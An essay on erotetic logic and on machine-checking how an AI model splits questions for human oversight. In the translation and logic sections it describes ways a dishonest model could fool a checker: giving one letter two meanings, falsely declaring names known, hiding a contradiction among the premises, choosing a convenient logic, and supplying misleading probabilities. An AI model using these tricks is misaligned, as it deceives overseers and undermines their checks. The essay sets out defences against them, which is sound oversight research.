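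A systematic search will find a proof of any first-order entailment that holds. If the questions have finitely many answers, both conditions for erotetic implication are entailments, so a checker would eventually approve every valid step. If a step is invalid, the checker might find a counterexample or search forever.

Evocation is even harder to check, because it also requires that the premises do *not* entail any answer to the question. In his essay in Cordes's volume, Wiśniewski explains that no program can list all the valid cases in first-order logic, though people can settle particular cases by finding a counterexample. The strong version of erotetic implication has a similar negative requirement, which excludes irrelevant questions about the moon but makes validity harder to check.

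An overseer can avoid all this if her questions are about a fixed, finite list of things, such as the numbered bolts of one bridge, because propositional logic can then handle them.

### Checking a whole list at once

Twenty yes-or-no sub-questions have more than a million combinations of answers, so testing joint sufficiency one combination at a time could take a lot of computation. *Question Answering*, by ten Cate and Shan, instead translates question entailment in partition semantics into a single entailment of classical logic. The test is whether two situations that agree on every sub-question must also agree on the main question.

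Take James, who may visit his teacher if and only if he is vaccinated or exempt. Let v, e and a mean that he is vaccinated, exempt and allowed to visit, and let v′, e′ and a′ mean the same in the other situation. His two sub-questions settle the main question if and only if:

v ↔ v′, e ↔ e′, a ↔ (v ∨ e), a′ ↔ (v′ ∨ e′) ⊨ a ↔ a′

This holds because two situations with the same vaccination and exemption status must have the same rule for visiting, and so the same result. If we remove e ↔ e′, it fails. The counterexample is a pair of situations where James is unvaccinated in both but exempt in only one.

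ten Cate and Shan also prove something an overseer could use. They rely on Craig's interpolation theorem, which van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, states simply: if φ entails ψ, there is a statement that follows from φ, entails ψ, and uses only the vocabulary they share. By arranging the two situations so that they share only the vocabulary of the sub-questions, ten Cate and Shan show that if the sub-questions settle the main question, one can write its answer as a combination of sub-answers. A successful test therefore guarantees that a rule for combining the answers exists, and the proof can supply it. The overseer doesn't have to take the rule from the model that suggested the split. However, every question is safe in partition semantics, so she still needs the soundness test to catch a loaded sub-question.

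### Programs and proof systems that exist

Logicians have automated some of this. *Automated Generation of Erotetic Search Scenarios* (Chlebowski, Komosinski and Kups, 2017) uses a computer to generate search scenarios and score them on several criteria, then studies how the criteria relate to one another. *Generating Cooperative Question-Responses by Means of Erotetic Search Scenarios* (Łupkowski and Leszczyńska-Jasion, 2015) presents a procedure, written in the programming language Prolog, that lets a database respond to a user's question with a helpful question.

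Scoring matters because a valid search can still be a bad one. Hamami (2010), in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry meets Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, quotes Hintikka's comparison with chess. Someone who knows only which moves are legal can't really play, and rules of inference likewise specify which steps a reasoner may take but not which she should take. A checker of erotetic implication tests only whether the steps are permitted, so it would approve a search that used 999,999 questions where 20 would do.

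In the method of Socratic proofs, which Wiśniewski invented, a program solves a problem about logic by transforming one question into another until the answer is obvious. Leszczyńska (2004), in *Socratic Proofs for Some Normal Modal Propositional Logics*, gives a four-line example. Let p be "Andrew flew by Air France" and q be "Andrew left for Paris":

1. Is "if p → q and p, then q" a logical truth?
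2. Does "p → q and p" entail q?
3. Do p → q and p, as separate premises, entail q?
4. Do not-p and p entail q, and do q and p entail q?

The answer to the last line is "yes", because contradictory premises entail everything in classical logic and q entails itself. A "yes" to any line is equivalent to a "yes" to the line before, so the answer to the opening question is also "yes". Every transition is a valid erotetic implication, and nobody has to answer any questions along the way. For propositional logic, the method always produces a "yes" or "no" answer.

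*Dorota Leszczyńska-Jasion, The Method of Socratic Proofs* (Conti, 2026) reviews a 2025 book that develops such systems for first-order logic, for logics of necessity and possibility, and for intuitionistic logic. The book also translates Socratic proofs into a standard format, which is convenient for oversight because a separate program could then check them. But a Socratic proof splits only questions about what follows from what. It could run inside a checker, but the transport planner can't use it to work out what to ask about her two designs.

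*A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (Millson, 2018) gives rules for proving that statements evoke a question or that one question regularly implies another. A defeasible inference is one that new information can cancel. "Someone let the cat in" may raise the question of who did, but the question no longer arises once we learn it was Andrew. Millson attaches to each inference a set of "defeaters", statements that would block it. The calculus proves all and only the valid inferences of these kinds in propositional logic. It leaves out implications that aren't regular, such as the step from the four-way question about A and B to "Is A right?"

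### Correct answers that say nothing

Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a formal proof. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one of them, Lean 4, to find answers as well as prove them. The problem "Solve x² − 1 = 0" becomes the claim that a solution exists, with a blank for the solution. Lean keeps a list of blanks to fill and goals to prove. A step may replace a goal with several smaller ones, and the problem is solved when the list is empty. In effect, Lean verifies every split in the decomposition.

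Liu and colleagues prove that any answer the system produces satisfies the stated problem. They assume that each problem has an answer, but a mistake about this does little harm, because if no answer exists, no proof will succeed unless the problem's conditions contradict one another. By contrast, a worker who has to choose which of two software libraries is at fault can always pick one, even when neither is.

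An answer can be proved correct and still be useless. Asked to calculate the limit of 2/n as n grows, a system could reply "the limit of 2/n as n grows", which is correct. A solver can also restate the problem's own condition, like answering "Which library caused the fault?" with "the one that caused it". Such replies aren't direct answers, because they give less than the question asked for. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each answer with a reference answer, allowing only simple automatic steps to show that the two are equal. The results agreed almost perfectly with human judgments (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). But an overseer asking a new question has no reference answer to compare against.

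Finding an answer was also harder than proving a given one. On one set of problems, the best system solved 24 per cent when it had to find the answer and 48 per cent when it was given the answer to prove. Current models are far stronger, so only the gap is still of much interest.

### Who writes the formulas?

People ask questions in ordinary language, so the questions must be translated into a formal language before a checker can run. Wiśniewski accepts that his definition of validity applies to ordinary questions only indirectly, but replies that his logic is no worse off than any other formal logic. That is a fair defence of the theory, but an overseer has a further worry, because the model she is supervising may be the translator.

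Suppose her main question is "Is this program secure?" The model uses the letter s to mean "the program is secure" when it translates the main question, but "the program passed the security scan" when it writes the sub-question for a worker. The worker truthfully reports that the program passed. Because s appears in both places, the checker accepts the inference.

ten Cate and Shan's system makes another trap visible. "Who is going to the party?" settles "Is John going?" only if it is known who John is, and their translation requires the user to declare which names are known in this sense. In the same way, a list of the servers that an attacker reached, by number, settles whether he reached the payroll server only if the overseer knows which number that is. A dishonest translator could declare "the payroll server" a known name and get a pass that the list doesn't deserve.

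One defence is a glossary that gives every letter a single meaning in plain language. Workers see these meanings instead of the model's wording. If the overseer fixes the entries for her main question before the model proposes a split, the model can't redefine "secure" later. She can also ask two systems to translate the same sentence independently using the glossary, and have the checker test whether the translations are equivalent. In a debate, the opponent could challenge a translation as he would any other claim. These measures still require some trust, because two translators can make the same mistake and a glossary entry can be vague, but they confine that trust to a list that people can read.

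### Reasons that only make an answer likely

A checker that requires entailment would reject the transport planner's case for the second design, along with nearly every honest argument about policy or medicine. Her case would pass if she added the implication statement as a premise, but the checker would not test whether that premise is true.

Loosening the standard is difficult because extra premises can cancel likely support, whereas they never cancel classical entailment. Learning that the second design would take 15 years longer to build, for example, could reverse the planner's conclusion. A checker therefore couldn't approve a step once and never recheck it, as it can with classical entailment. Millson's defeaters keep track of such exceptions, but the inferences his calculus proves still rest on classical entailment, so it wouldn't approve the planner's original step either.

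Another option is to assign probabilities to the premises. If two premises are each 95 per cent likely, any conclusion they entail is at least 90 per cent likely. A program can calculate such limits for larger sets of statements, although the number of cases again doubles with each new statement.

Probabilities could also replace the narrowing condition. Hamami draws on work by Robert van Rooij that uses information theory and decision theory to measure how informative or relevant a question is. Suppose an argument has two independent steps, A and B, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The uncertainty about whether both are right is 0.81 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Answering "Is A right?" reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, so the question's value is about 0.31 bits. "Is the moon full?" has a value of zero. These values match common sense much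 better than erotetic implication, which doesn't allow a direct step to "Is A right?"

The drawback is that somebody has to supply the probabilities, including how the statements depend on one another, and a dishonest model could supply misleading ones. The stability condition used in prover-estimator debate limits the damage from small errors, but a checker would first need to know the rule that combines the sub-answers.

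### Which logic should the program use?

Whether a step is valid depends on the logic the checker uses. In classical logic, if the premises are contradictory, any sub-question meets both conditions for erotetic implication. A model could exploit this by hiding a contradiction in a long list of premises, and the checker would then accept every step. The checker should therefore either test the premises for consistency first or use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything.

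Wiśniewski replies to disagreements of this kind that inferential erotetic logic is neutral. Its definitions need some notion of truth and entailment for statements, but the user can substitute a different one. *Erotetic Search Scenarios and Three-Valued Logic* (2016), the source of the scenarios with the answer "not known", makes such a substitution, and logicians have built Socratic proof systems for some paraconsistent logics.

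This is an advantage, but it answers only part of the objection. In 1958 Charles Hamblin proposed that the possible answers to a question are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Partition semantics adopts this, but inferential erotetic logic rejects it, as Leszczyńska-Jasion explains. Changing the notion of entailment doesn't settle that dispute, which is about what a question is. In the introduction to the volume, Cordes calls the rival approaches to questions mostly incompatible.

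A model might choose whichever logic makes its argument valid. An overseer can prevent this by choosing the logic herself before she sees the decomposition. If a lot depends on the result, she could run the check in several logics and look closely at any step that is valid in some but not in others.

### The program and the judge

If the questions are in propositional form and of moderate size, a program could already check much of a decomposition. It could confirm that the premises are consistent, don't settle the main question by themselves, and leave each of its answers possible. The last two tests would have caught the pointless question about Andrew's breakfast and the search in which no path led to Rome. The program could also confirm that every combination of sub-answers settles the main question, and that no sub-question presupposes more than the main question and the premises guarantee.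 But it couldn't determine whether a premise such as "If he flew by Air France, he left for Paris" is true.

Unlike a program, a human judge knows what the words mean and can weigh evidence that falls short of proof, but she overlooks gaps in the reasoning. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, judges accepted the claim about a film's political statement although the sub-claims didn't entail it. A program would have rejected this step at once and given a counterexample in which the reviewer was excited about something else.

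A checker would also have rejected most of the honest arguments, because a few quotations from a review rarely entail anything about it. Adding the implication statement as a premise would make the argument pass, but people would still have to judge that premise, so the checker would add little for arguments like these.

A machine check would help more where a few general rules apply to many cases. Suppose an AI decides thousands of visa applications under 30 written rules, each translated into a formula. A lawyer could compare the 30 formulas with the law once, and a program could then check that the questions put to each applicant settle the case. People would still have to check the applicants' answers, but nobody would have to judge thousands of implication statements by eye.
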